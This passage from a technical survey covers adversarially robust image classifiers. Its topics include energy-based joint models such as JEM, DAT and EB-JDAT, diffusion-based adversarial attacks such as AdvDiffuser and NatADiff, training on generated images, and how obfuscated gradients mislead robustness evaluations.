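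Nobody can compute C, which is a sum over every possible image, so the density is "unnormalised". Comparing two images doesn't require C. If one image's scores are all 3 lower than another's, the two have the same label probabilities, but the first is e³ ≈ 20 times less probable under the model. The extra-class GAN also uses the overall level of the scores, to recognise a generator's images, but JEM has no generator.

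Training raises log p(y | x) + log p(x). The first term is the ordinary classification objective. The second has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial\theta}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\left[\frac{\partial E(x')}{\partial\theta}\right]-\frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial\theta},$$

where θ stands for the weights and x′ for an image drawn from the model. Following this gradient lowers the energy of real images and raises that of the model's own images. The network therefore does a critic's work, and it also has to supply the generated images.

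### Sampling by noisy gradient steps

JEM draws its images with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts from random noise and repeats the step

$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial x}+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\alpha).$$

The gradient makes the image more probable, and the fresh noise ε keeps the process from settling at the nearest minimum. With many small steps, the process produces each kind of image roughly in proportion to its probability.

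Running many sampling steps for every weight update would take too much computation. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), JEM takes about 20 steps per update and continues from stored images. Grathwohl and colleagues found that reusing old images cuts computation by a factor of about ten but makes training less stable. They also set the noise and the step size separately, which speeds up sampling but biases it.

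A one-number "image" with energy x²/2 shows how large the bias can be. Correct samples have a standard deviation of 1. With α = 0.1 and the matching noise, SGLD produces samples with a standard deviation of 1.01. Cutting the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 without changing the step reduces the samples' standard deviation to 0.03, so they cluster around the most probable value.

The objective is another source of instability because it widens the gap between two average energies and puts no limit on that gap. If the sampler fails to find low-energy images, the network can keep widening the gap without learning anything useful, much like a Wasserstein critic without a Lipschitz condition.

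Grathwohl and colleagues also left out batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using averages over the current batch. Omitting it accounts for most of JEM's lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 95.8% accurate with batch normalisation and 93.6% without it, while JEM reached 92.9%. JEM's images had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 38.4, compared with 25.5 for a GAN of the time. *JEM++* (Yang and Ji, 2021) brings back batch normalisation and trains stably at a learning rate that makes JEM fail.

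### Why a robust classifier's gradients look like image features

SGLD, used in JEM, and PGD, used in adversarial training, both follow the gradient of a network's output with respect to the pixels. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that both training methods find an input that strongly activates some output, then change the weights to weaken that activation. An adversarially trained classifier may therefore already be partly generative. One sign of this is that a targeted attack on it tends to add visible features of the target class, while an attack on an ordinary classifier adds what looks like noise.

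The linear case suggests a reason. Suppose a pixel has on average 0.02 more ink in 7s than in 1s, and its weight in the score for "7" is w. The pixel then adds 0.02w to the gap between the average scores of 7s and 1s. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 can lower the score of every 7 by 0.1w and raise the score of every 1 by 0.1w, which narrows the gap by 0.2w. Adversarial training therefore pushes this weight towards zero. A pixel in the top stroke of the 7, with 0.6 more ink on average, still adds 0.4w after the attack, so it keeps its weight. The gradient of a linear classifier consists of its weights, so after adversarial training the gradient traces the stroke.

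*A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) gives the more general account needed for deep networks. It describes adversarial training in terms of energy-based models, treating PGD examples as samples from the model.

Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, trained the classifier inside JEM++ on adversarial examples and found that this made training more stable. The resulting model's images had an FID of 41.2, compared with 48.3 for plain JEM++ and 85.1 for a robust classifier without an energy model. Starting the sampling with a targeted attack improved the Inception Score from 8.71 to 9.28 but worsened FID to 47.9. Reduced diversity may explain why only one score improved, since they acknowledge that their images are less diverse than those of standard energy-based models. They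 also claim better robustness but give no figures for it.

### One detector per class

Yin, Kolouri and Rohde start from the critic and turn it into a classifier. Their detector h_k for class k trains to lower

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\neq k}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(h_k(x+\delta),0\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{y=k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x),1\big)\Big].$$

PGD alters only images from the other classes, which the detector should reject. Each detector resembles one output of Matyasko and Chau's critic, except that PGD attacks the detector itself rather than a separate classifier.

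The perturbed images take the place of a GAN's generated images. GAN theory implies that if the attack had no limit, the perturbed images would come to match class k exactly, and the detector could do no better than output ½ everywhere. The limit ε prevents this exact match, so the detector retains some information about where the images of its class lie.

One version of the system uses the detectors to check an ordinary classifier's answers. Another drops the ordinary classifier, chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. This second version shows that critics can also classify, as the reviewer suspected.

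Comparing scores from separately trained detectors is questionable in theory, because it assumes they share one normalising constant. Grathwohl and colleagues raise this objection to energy models trained class by class, and JEM's accuracy fell to 30.1% when they trained it that way. The problem is probably smaller for the detectors, since each is trained to answer a yes-or-no question, which fixes the zero point of its score.

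On MNIST, Yin, Kolouri and Rohde compared the detectors with the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Both were trained on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.4, the PGD-trained network's error rose from 8% to 94%, while the detectors kept much of their robustness. On CIFAR-10 the two had similar error rates under attack, but attacks on the detectors produced more visible features of the target class. The PGD-trained network also gave high scores to images that were hard to recognise, whereas images with high detector scores had clear content.

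The researchers based these comparisons of appearance on example pictures, without testing them on people, and designed all the attacks themselves. They call the amount of computation a major drawback, since ten classes need ten adversarially trained networks.

### Dual adversarial training

Yin, Li and Rohde (2022), in *Learning Energy-Based Models with Adversarial Training*, showed that a detector of this kind learns the support of the data, meaning where real images lie but not how common each kind is. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, then built such a detector into a single classifier. They call the method dual adversarial training (DAT), a name that also appeared in the title of their first version (2025). Its loss is

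$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x_{\text{adv}})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log\sigma(-E(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{contrast}}\big[\log(1-\sigma(-E(x)))\big],$$

where x_adv is a PGD example and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The other two train a critic, and σ(−E(x)) works out to exactly the extra-class GAN's D(x).

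Only the source of the fake images is new. DAT starts from unrelated photographs and changes each one in T gradient steps that lower its energy, without adding noise. If the classifier assigns low energy to images that don't look real, these steps tend to reach them, and training then raises their energy.

The logistic function also stabilizes training. Once a real image has an energy of −5, its gradient with respect to the weights is only 0.7% of what it would be in JEM, so energies don't diverge. The drawback is that the ideal solution gives every real image an energy of 0, so it contains no information about which images are common.

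Training has two stages. The first is standard adversarial training of the classifier, which researchers can skip by downloading a classifier already trained this way. The second is the joint training, which runs with the batch-normalisation averages frozen. The whole process takes 1.05 to 1.56 times as much computation as standard adversarial training. Yin, Zhang and colleagues report that no run diverged.

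### Aligning three kinds of energy

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, keep SGLD and add an adversarial term. They first measured how much an attack changes the energy of a CIFAR-10 image. The average difference was 10.18 for an ordinary classifier, 5.93 for JEM and 1.46 after PGD training, and accuracy under PGD was 0.06%, 7.28% and 55.08% respectively. They concluded that aligning the energies of clean and attacked images makes a classifier robust, and that aligning the energies of clean and generated images enables it to generate images.

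The link to robustness is partly built in, because energy is computed from the class scores. A classifier whose scores hardly move under attack will have both a small energy difference and high robust accuracy. Still, the difference gives training something to reduce:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}}\big(E(\tilde{x})-E(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here x̃ is an altered version of x within the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel. Each update of their method, EB-JDAT, combines three parts:

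1. Generate images with SGLD, then lower the energy of real images relative to the generated ones.
2. Alter the real images in five steps towards higher energy, then pull the energy of the altered images back towards that of the clean ones.
3. Train the classifier to label the altered images correctly.

The paper prints the gradients for the first two parts with the same signs, but the signs should be opposite. The list therefore follows the stated objective instead.

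### Results beside standard adversarial training

The table gives CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. SADA-JEM is a later, steadier version of JEM.

| Model | Attack limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 8/255, max norm | 92.9% | 4.3% | 38.4 |
| SADA-JEM | 8/255, max norm | 96.0% | 29.6% | 17.4 |
| Adversarial training alone | 8/255, max norm | 89.0% | 63.0% | 173.5 |
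| EB-JDAT on JEM++ | 8/255, max norm | 90.4% | 64.6% | 39.7 |
| EB-JDAT on SADA-JEM | 8/255, max norm | 90.4% | 66.3% | 27.4 |
| JEM | 0.5, Euclidean | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.5, Euclidean | 92.4% | 75.7% | 28.4 |
| DAT, T = 40 | 0.5, Euclidean | 91.9% | 75.8% | 9.1 |
| DAT, T = 50 | 0.5, Euclidean | 90.7% | 74.7% | 7.6 |

JEM's two rows show why the robust accuracies of EB-JDAT and DAT are not comparable. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, more than three times the limit in the DAT tests.

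FID values depend on both the network and the sampling procedure. Jiang, Wang and colleagues report an FID of 30.7 or 177.9 for one earlier model, depending on which images sampling starts from. A similar difference in sampling may explain much of the gap between the two adversarially trained models without a generative term (173.5 and 28.4).

EB-JDAT's robust accuracy is about 11 points above the best of nine adversarial training methods that the paper tests on the same type of network (55.5%). The energy terms explain little of that lead, because adversarial training alone already reached 63.0% in the same set-up. Adding the energy terms to JEM++ gained 1.6 points of robust accuracy and 1.4 of clean accuracy, made the images far better, and prevented a collapse that otherwise came at epoch 41. Jiang, Wang and colleagues didn't adapt AutoAttack to their defence, so a tailored attack might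 succeed more often. (Their introduction also attributes a figure of 68.76% to AutoAttack, but their results table lists it under PGD.)

DAT improves image quality with almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it loses more accuracy on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 72.2% to 65.8% and robust accuracy from 47.8% to 45.9%, while FID improved from 23.6 to 10.7. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, robust accuracy stayed at 40.0% and FID improved from 15.1 to 6.9, but clean accuracy fell from 64.9% to 61.3%. These losses contradict the claim of Yin, Zhang and colleagues that such models "need not compromise on any dimension".

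Their largest ImageNet model has an FID of 3.29, about the same as a specialised image generator, VAR-d16 (3.30). Its robust accuracy is 56.4%, compared with 33.4% for the baseline, but this comparison is unfair to the baseline, which was trained against max-norm attacks but tested against Euclidean ones.

DAT also comes close to Matyasko and Chau's goal of forcing an attack to produce a convincing image of the target class. Yin, Zhang and colleagues ran targeted attacks on DAT and on RATIO, an earlier robust classifier that also trains on unrelated photographs. When both classifiers were about 89% confident in the target class, the images made against DAT had an FID of 25.5, compared with 43.2 for those made against RATIO. People did not judge the images, so it is unknown how many people would have agreed with the new labels.

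### Agreement with people

Training one network to both classify and model images requires choosing how much weight to give each task. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained 11 JEMs that differ only in this weight, α. At α = 0 the network learns only to classify, and at α = 1 it learns only to model images. They rescaled the two gradients to similar sizes because otherwise one could dominate the other regardless of α.

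They then compared the models with people in six ways:

| Comparison | Best α |
|---|---|
| Parts of an image that people find informative | 0.3 |
| Judgements of how glossy a surface is | 0.5 |
| Similarity of distorted image patches | 0.6 |
| Mistakes on distorted photographs | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Preference for shape over texture | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Spread of people's labels for ambiguous images | 0.8 |

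An earlier study credited generative training with more human-like judgements of gloss, but it compared networks of different designs. When the design was held fixed, the purely discriminative JEM's judgements were more human-like than the purely generative one's, and an equal mixture of the two did best.

The advantage of a mixture is less surprising on tests that involve naming objects, since a model with α = 1 never trains on labels. On the shape test, where each picture combines one object's outline with another's texture, the preference for shape kept rising with α. An intermediate α apparently did best because the comparison also counted accuracy. Even the best mixtures chose the shape only about 70% of the time, compared with about 96% for people.

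None of the six tests uses adversarial attacks, and Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that agreement with people doesn't guarantee robustness. The results still give reason to expect that some generative training makes a classifier rely on features that people also use. They don't identify one best value of α, and the explanations for the differences between tests came after the results.

### What a separate critic still offers

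A shared network measures realism with the same class scores that an attacker manipulates. Suppose an image of a 7 scores 4 for "7" and 0 for the other nine digits. The exponentials of these scores add up to 63.6, and the network treats this sum as proportional to the image's probability. If a targeted attack raises the score for "1" to 6, the sum becomes 466. The classifier now gives the wrong answer, and the network rates the image as about seven times more probable. A critic with separate weights could still detect the added noise.

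DAT and EB-JDAT train against this kind of failure, but neither provides a check that is independent of the classifier. Matyasko and Chau's critic provides one only during training, because they discard it afterwards. Keeping a second network at test time isn't necessarily safer. On MNIST, Yin, Kolouri and Rohde's detectors detected attacks better on their own than when combined with an ordinary classifier.

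A separate critic also lets the classifier use its capacity for classification. In DAT, the two tasks trade off against each other. Raising T from 40 to 50 on CIFAR-10 improved FID from 9.1 to 7.6 but lowered both clean and robust accuracy by more than a point. However, DAT needs only first-order gradients to update its weights, while Matyasko and Chau's defence needs second-order ones. The experiments on DAT and EB-JDAT did not test a version with a separate critic, so they don't show whether separating the two roles would recover the lost accuracy.

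## Using a diffusion model in place of the GAN

Like JEM, a diffusion model makes an image from noise in many small steps, but a network trained only to remove noise determines the direction of each step. Diffusion models have replaced GANs in much of the work on robust classifiers, where they have two uses. An attacker can steer the model towards images that a classifier gets wrong. Researchers can also use the model to generate ordinary extra images, then run standard adversarial training with PGD on them.

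### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, researchers mix each real image x₀ with random noise ε in varying proportions,

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon,$$

where a_t falls from almost 1 (a clean image) to almost 0 (pure noise) over some hundreds of steps. The network, called the denoiser, learns to predict ε from x_t. Solving the formula for x₀ then gives an estimate of the clean image, but a poor one while the noise is strong. At a_t = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise shifts the estimated pixel by about 1, whereas at a_t = 0.9 it shifts it by only 0.03. The model therefore starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and runs the denoiser again. The early steps settle the large shapes and the later ones fill in detail. A class label or a text prompt, given to the denoiser as a second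 input, determines what the image shows.

### Adding a push towards the wrong class

The predicted noise also shows in which direction an image becomes more probable, so an attacker can add a classifier's gradient to it at every step. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, describe the general form, which comes from an earlier attack called AdvDiff:

$$\text{direction}=\nabla\log p(x)+\omega\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)+s\,\nabla\log p_f(\tilde y\mid x).$$

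The first two terms come from the diffusion model and favour realistic images of the intended class y. The third comes from the classifier f under attack and favours the wrong class ỹ. The weights ω and s set the balance between these terms.

The denoiser thus serves the same purpose as a GAN's discriminator, by repeatedly pulling the image back towards realistic ones. But unlike the discriminator in Dunn and colleagues' fine-tuning method, it doesn't train during the attack, so it removes only what it has already learned to identify as noise.

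In 2023, Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *AdvDiffuser*, published what they believed to be the first attack of this kind. It can start from a photograph:

1. Use the classifier to compute a map of the regions that matter most for the true class.
2. Run one denoising step.
3. Run a short PGD attack on the result, with a limit smaller than the noise that the model handles at this step.
4. In the important regions, put back the original photograph with a matching amount of noise. Elsewhere, keep the attacked version.
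5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

The limit in step 3 shrinks as the noise does, so later denoising steps can smooth away obvious traces. If there is no photograph to start from, the attack does not use the map and generates a new image of a requested class.

On ImageNet, the attack left three adversarially trained networks with an accuracy of 0.2% to 0.6%. The same networks keep 29% to 38% when each pixel can change by up to 4/255. On CIFAR-10, it left three of the most robust networks with about 10% to 12%. (The CIFAR-10 table calls these figures success rates, but it gives 0.27% for an undefended network, so they must be the accuracy that remains.)

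Chen and colleagues also generated new faces to fool an adversarially trained gender classifier and compared them with faces from Song and colleagues' GAN search. The diffusion attack succeeded more often (99.1% against 91.1%), produced images with a better FID (8.4 against 15.6) and took about half as long per image (12.8 seconds against 23.6).

Their results section includes no test in which people labelled the images. For altered photographs, the map should help preserve the label by protecting the object, but it comes from the classifier under attack. If that classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them, the map will protect the water and let the attack change the boat. For new images, the label is correct only if the diffusion model drew the requested class.

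### Steering to where two classes meet

Collins and colleagues found that adding an ordinary classifier's gradient still tends to make only a nearly invisible change to the image that the same noise would produce without it. Like Dunn and colleagues, they suspect this happens because misclassified images lie so close to most realistic ones.

One of the two remedies in NatADiff (ICLR 2026) is to average the classifier's scores over several rotated, cropped or shifted copies of the estimated clean image. Faint noise usually fools the classifier only at one exact position, so averaging tends to cancel its effect, while the effect of a visible feature of the wrong class remains.

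The second remedy changes what the diffusion model draws. Many photographs that classifiers get wrong contain something typical of another class, and NatADiff asks for such a mixture directly. In their conference slides, Collins and colleagues use a bee that a classifier should mistake for an ostrich. The predicted noise becomes

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_{\text{bee}}+\mu\,\rho\,v_{\text{ostrich and bee}}-s\,\beta_t\,g.$$

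Each v is the change that a text prompt makes to the prediction. The vector g is the classifier's averaged gradient scaled to length 1, β_t is the noise level, and ω, ρ and s are weights. The number μ sets how much of the mixed prompt to use. It starts at 0.2, and if the classifier does not give the finished image the wrong label, the attack raises both μ and s and starts again.

The table gives results for attacks designed against ResNet-50. The averages over other classifiers leave out ResNet-50 itself, which the published averages include.

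| Attack | Success against ResNet-50 | Average over eight other classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (photographs) | 5.3% | 5.7% | 58.0 |
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | not reported |
| ACA, an earlier diffusion attack | 78.8% | 49.6% | 65.0 |
| diffusion with a plain classifier gradient | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 |

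PGD examples hardly transfer to the other classifiers, which make barely more mistakes on them than on untouched photographs. NatADiff's images mislead most of the other classifiers, including two adversarially trained ones (65.3% and 66.8%).

Part of that transfer probably has nothing to do with the attack. With random wrong classes, the plain classifier gradient transfers in 31% to 35% of cases on average for each of the three very different classifiers it targets, even though its changes are almost invisible and such changes rarely transfer. A likelier cause is that classifiers disagree with the requested label on about a third of the images from this diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, even without an attack. A row for unattacked Stable Diffusion images would show whether this is right, but the comparison has only photographs as a baseline.

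Collins and colleagues also claim that their images resemble natural mistakes more closely than those made with the plain gradient. They measure this by the FID to ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. NatADiff is closer with random wrong classes (77.3 against 92.4 for attacks on ResNet-50) but slightly further away with similar ones (95.9 against 92.7). The best transfer and the closest resemblance to natural mistakes therefore come from different versions of the method.

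### Whether a mixed image has one true label

A success rate measures how often a classifier's prediction differs from the intended label. If an image generated as a bee contains a clear ostrich, every good classifier may predict "ostrich", and the attack counts as transferring perfectly though none of them is wrong. High transfer is therefore more ambiguous for NatADiff than for PGD, whose images keep their labels almost by construction.

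Three outcomes are possible when a prompt asks for two classes:

- The picture shows a bee with something typical of ostriches, such as a dry plain. It has one true label, and a classifier that answers "ostrich" is wrong.
- The picture shows both animals. Either answer describes something in it, and only a rule about the main subject can choose between them.
- The picture shows a creature with features of both. People may disagree, in which case it has no true label.

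Collins and colleagues aim for the first outcome. Their formal definition assumes a perfect human observer who gives each image exactly one label, but their main experiments do not include real observers. The restarts make the problem worse for robust classifiers. If the first attempt fails to fool a classifier, the second uses a stronger mixture, so the images that finally "fool" it are the most likely to show the other class.

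The attacks on ViT-H, the largest classifier in the study, provide slight evidence of this. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the FID rose to 88.0, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that visible faults inflated the success rate.

Brown and colleagues' strict standard for judges would suit such images, since every judge would have to see a bee and rule out an ostrich. Images that fail could still be useful for training if they were labelled with the share of votes for each class. A single label "bee" would penalise a classifier for detecting an ostrich that is there.

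### ScoreAdv and other attacks

*ScoreAdv* takes a single gradient step towards the wrong class after each denoising step, without an inner PGD attack. When the image is finished, the attack adds noise back, shifts the noisy image towards the wrong class and repeats the process. Like AdvDiffuser, it can also use a map to protect the main object of a photograph. It bases the map on how much each region raises the class score, because gradient-based maps can be unstable.

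ScoreAdv's success rate was 97.6% against ResNet-50, 100% against VGG19, 93.4% against Inception-v3 and 88.7% against a vision transformer, ViT-B. On average, between 49.8% and 57.3% of the attacks transferred to other classifiers. These figures are not comparable with NatADiff's. The average transfer rate for PGD attacks on ResNet-50 was 23.8% in the ScoreAdv tests but 7.3% in the NatADiff tests, so the classifiers and settings must differ considerably.

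ScoreAdv's image quality is only slightly better than AdvDiffuser's, with an FID of 44.9 against 45.4 and an LPIPS (a learned measure of visual difference) of 0.124 against 0.137. Lower is better for both. Its clearer advantage is against DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean each image before classification. DiffPure reduced PGD's success rate from 94.2% to 43.0%, but ScoreAdv's only from 93.4% to 74.7%. This is as expected, since ScoreAdv's changes have already survived a denoiser.

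The main experiments again use automatic scores and no human labels. We can only assume that a photograph whose main object stays in place is less likely to change class than one of NatADiff's mixtures. Jiang and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about this. Their attack first adapts the diffusion model to one photograph, and without that adaptation, even slight changes to the latent code can greatly alter what the image shows. Fazlija and colleagues also tested three other diffusion attacks on human judges, who noticed the alterations in all three.

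*SD-NAE* adjusts the embedding of the class name in the text prompt instead of the latent code. The attack in *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang, 2026) needs only the classifier's predicted labels, not its scores or gradients.

Memory is a further obstacle, because an attack that optimises the latent code has to send gradients back through the denoising steps. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, note that the memory this takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Their attack uses reversible steps, so it can recalculate intermediate images as needed instead of storing them all.

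### Extra images for ordinary adversarial training

In the second role, the diffusion model supplies extra training images and is not used in the attack. Researchers train it on the classifier's training images, generate many new images with class labels, and run ordinary adversarial training on the original and generated images together. Rob-GAN had used a GAN's images in much the same way.

An early comparison suggests how well generated images can replace real ones. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained one CIFAR-10 network with extra real images and another of the same design with images from a diffusion model that had seen only the CIFAR-10 training set. Chen and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 82.3% for the first network and 80.4% for the second, for changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5. Gowal and colleagues took up the approach the same year in *Improving Robustness using Generated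 Data*.

Wang and colleagues (2023) then established the recipe that most later work follows. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares it with later variants, including a modified network design by Peng and colleagues (2023) and a vision transformer by Wu and colleagues (2025). All robust accuracies are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

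| Training | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | RaWRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% |
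| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |

The last row is the highest in this comparison, but it isn't necessarily the record, because the table leaves out a later step. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) builds on the same recipe.

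Progress has slowed. The first million generated images came with a gain of eight points, even with a smaller network, but the improvement in the three years after Wang and colleagues' best result was 1.3 points. The images don't account for all of the gain, because the models using larger sets were also trained for longer. With one million images, doubling the number of training epochs raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points.

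On ImageNet, with the network held fixed, adding four million generated images raised robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 from 49.4% to 54.3% for a ConvNeXt-B and from 51.6% to 54.9% for a ViT-B/16. Clean accuracy also rose, by 2.5 and 0.9 points respectively.

A model trained on 50,000 images can teach a classifier something beyond those images, probably in part because the images it generates reduce robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images starts to fall during adversarial training even as the training loss keeps improving. A classifier that sees millions of different images has less opportunity to memorise them. Earlier work mostly attributed the benefit to the quality of the generated images, but Huang and colleagues suspect that quality is not the main factor. They cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, which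 also suggests that most of the generated images are labelled correctly.

### Borrowing the denoiser's features

Huang and colleagues' own addition uses the diffusion model during training in a different way. To predict noise, the denoiser has to compute features of the image, and these turn out to be useful for recognition. The method freezes the denoiser, feeds it a slightly noisy copy of the clean image, and rewards the classifier for computing similar features from the attacked image:

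$$L=L_{\text{adversarial training}}-1.2\,\cos\big(P(h_{\text{classifier}}),\,h_{\text{denoiser}}\big).$$

Here h is a list of features, and P is a small network that maps one list into the feature space of the other. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The denoiser and P are not needed after training, so the classifier runs at its usual speed.

Without generated images, the extra term raised CIFAR-10 robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% and clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. With one million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 63.4% to 64.1%. Huang and colleagues tested whether any network trained on noisy images would work by replacing the denoiser with a classifier trained on them. Robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% reached without the extra term, so learning to remove noise seems to matter.

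The denoiser's features are not robust enough to replace adversarial training. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, trained a small classifier on frozen features and reported 56% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same classifier got 44% under APGD, although AutoAttack includes a version of APGD and should be at least as strong. Randomness in the features may have made AutoAttack less effective, and Huang and colleagues report that robust accuracy drops substantially when an attack averages out the randomness.

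### Training on the attacks themselves

Extra images measurably improve robustness to small perturbations, but the benefit of training on diffusion-made adversarial examples is much less certain. Chen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on AdvDiffuser's output and tested them against other attacks. They compared these classifiers with a network given ordinary adversarial training with a Euclidean limit on perturbation size.

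| Attack | Trained on altered photographs | Trained on new images | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.8% | 61.2% | 90.2% |
| max norm, 8/255 | 8.0% | 22.8% | 33.4% |
| Euclidean, 1 | 7.8% | 25.4% | 38.6% |
| JPEG distortion | 3.0% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| recolouring | 39.0% | 34.4% | 38.0% |
| perceptual | 35.6% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| moving pixels | 1.5% | 6.8% | 0.4% |

On the last four attacks, which differ from anything used in training, the new images give an average of 22.3%, the altered photographs 19.8% and ordinary adversarial training 11.2%. Most of the improvement over ordinary adversarial training comes from the perceptual attack. Without that attack, the altered photographs average 14.5%, slightly below ordinary adversarial training at 14.9%, while the new images still lead it by about five points.

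That lead comes with a 29-point drop in clean accuracy. Generated images don't always cause such a drop, since Wang and colleagues' classifiers improved on clean images after training on millions of generated ones. The attack may have changed the true class of some of Chen and colleagues' new images, which would have put wrong labels into the training data. Nobody checked the labels, and the comparison lacks a classifier trained on the same diffusion model's images without the attack. The table also omits accuracy against AdvDiffuser, so it doesn't show whether the classifiers learned to resist the attack they trained on.

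Extra training images offer little protection against an unrestricted attack. Rebuffi and colleagues' network, which was trained on diffusion images, keeps 80.4% accuracy when changes stay within the Euclidean limit, but it was one of the networks that AdvDiffuser reduced to about 12%. Some of the apparent mistakes may be images whose true label had changed, but the gap is probably too wide for this to explain all of it.

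### Computing cost, and where a GAN still has the advantage

The two uses need different amounts of computation because the extra images don't depend on the classifier. Researchers generate them once and can reuse them for any network, and Wang and colleagues released theirs for download. Adversarial training then takes the most computation. Its ten PGD steps and one weight update require about eleven passes through the classifier for each image. The run with 20 million images lasted 2,400 epochs, compared with 200 for adversarial training alone.

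An adversarial example, by contrast, goes out of date as the classifier learns. NatADiff takes about 103 seconds per image on one high-end graphics card. At that rate, a single set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, would take 60 days, and making a fresh set for each of 200 epochs would take over 30 years. At AdvDiffuser's 12.8 seconds per face, each set would still take about a week. ScoreAdv runs three rounds of 1,000 denoising steps for every image, 3,000 in total. Using many cards in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

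A GAN remains useful here because a trained generator, such as AdvGAN's, needs only one forward pass per image. If the classifier is to be trained on new examples at every step, as in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, only a single-pass generator can supply whole images fast enough with a reasonable amount of computation. Gradients also have to pass through the generator only once, so it is practical to train the generator and classifier together.

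Trained generators are faster than diffusion models, but not every GAN-based method is. Song and colleagues' search through latent codes, for example, was slower than AdvDiffuser. A GAN's speed is also useful only where its images are good enough, which is more likely for narrow subjects such as digits, faces or traffic signs. For a varied collection such as ImageNet, or for a test set of a few thousand images that researchers make only once, a diffusion model's better images usually justify the slower generation.

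## Testing whether the trained classifier is robust

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on images where the tested attacks failed. One working attack is enough to refute a claimed defence. Since no number of failed attacks can prove that a defence works, anyone judging it has to find out whether the attacks failed because the classifier is robust or because the attacks were poor.

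### When gradients mislead the attacker

Most attacks follow the classifier's gradient, so a defence can look strong merely because its gradient is useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways this happens and a remedy for each:

- Part of the computation has no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel value of 0.66 with the ten digits 1111110000. A slightly different pixel value usually gives the same digits, so the gradient is zero. The attacker runs the defence as it is, but computes the gradient through a smooth approximation of it.
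- The defence makes random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one choice may be wrong for another, so the attacker averages over many.
- The computation is a long chain of steps. If each of 200 steps shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than a billionth of it remains. The attacker searches over other variables, chosen so that the gradient does not have to pass through the chain.

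Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 whose inventors claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. On CIFAR-10, they lowered the accuracy of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training from a claimed 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

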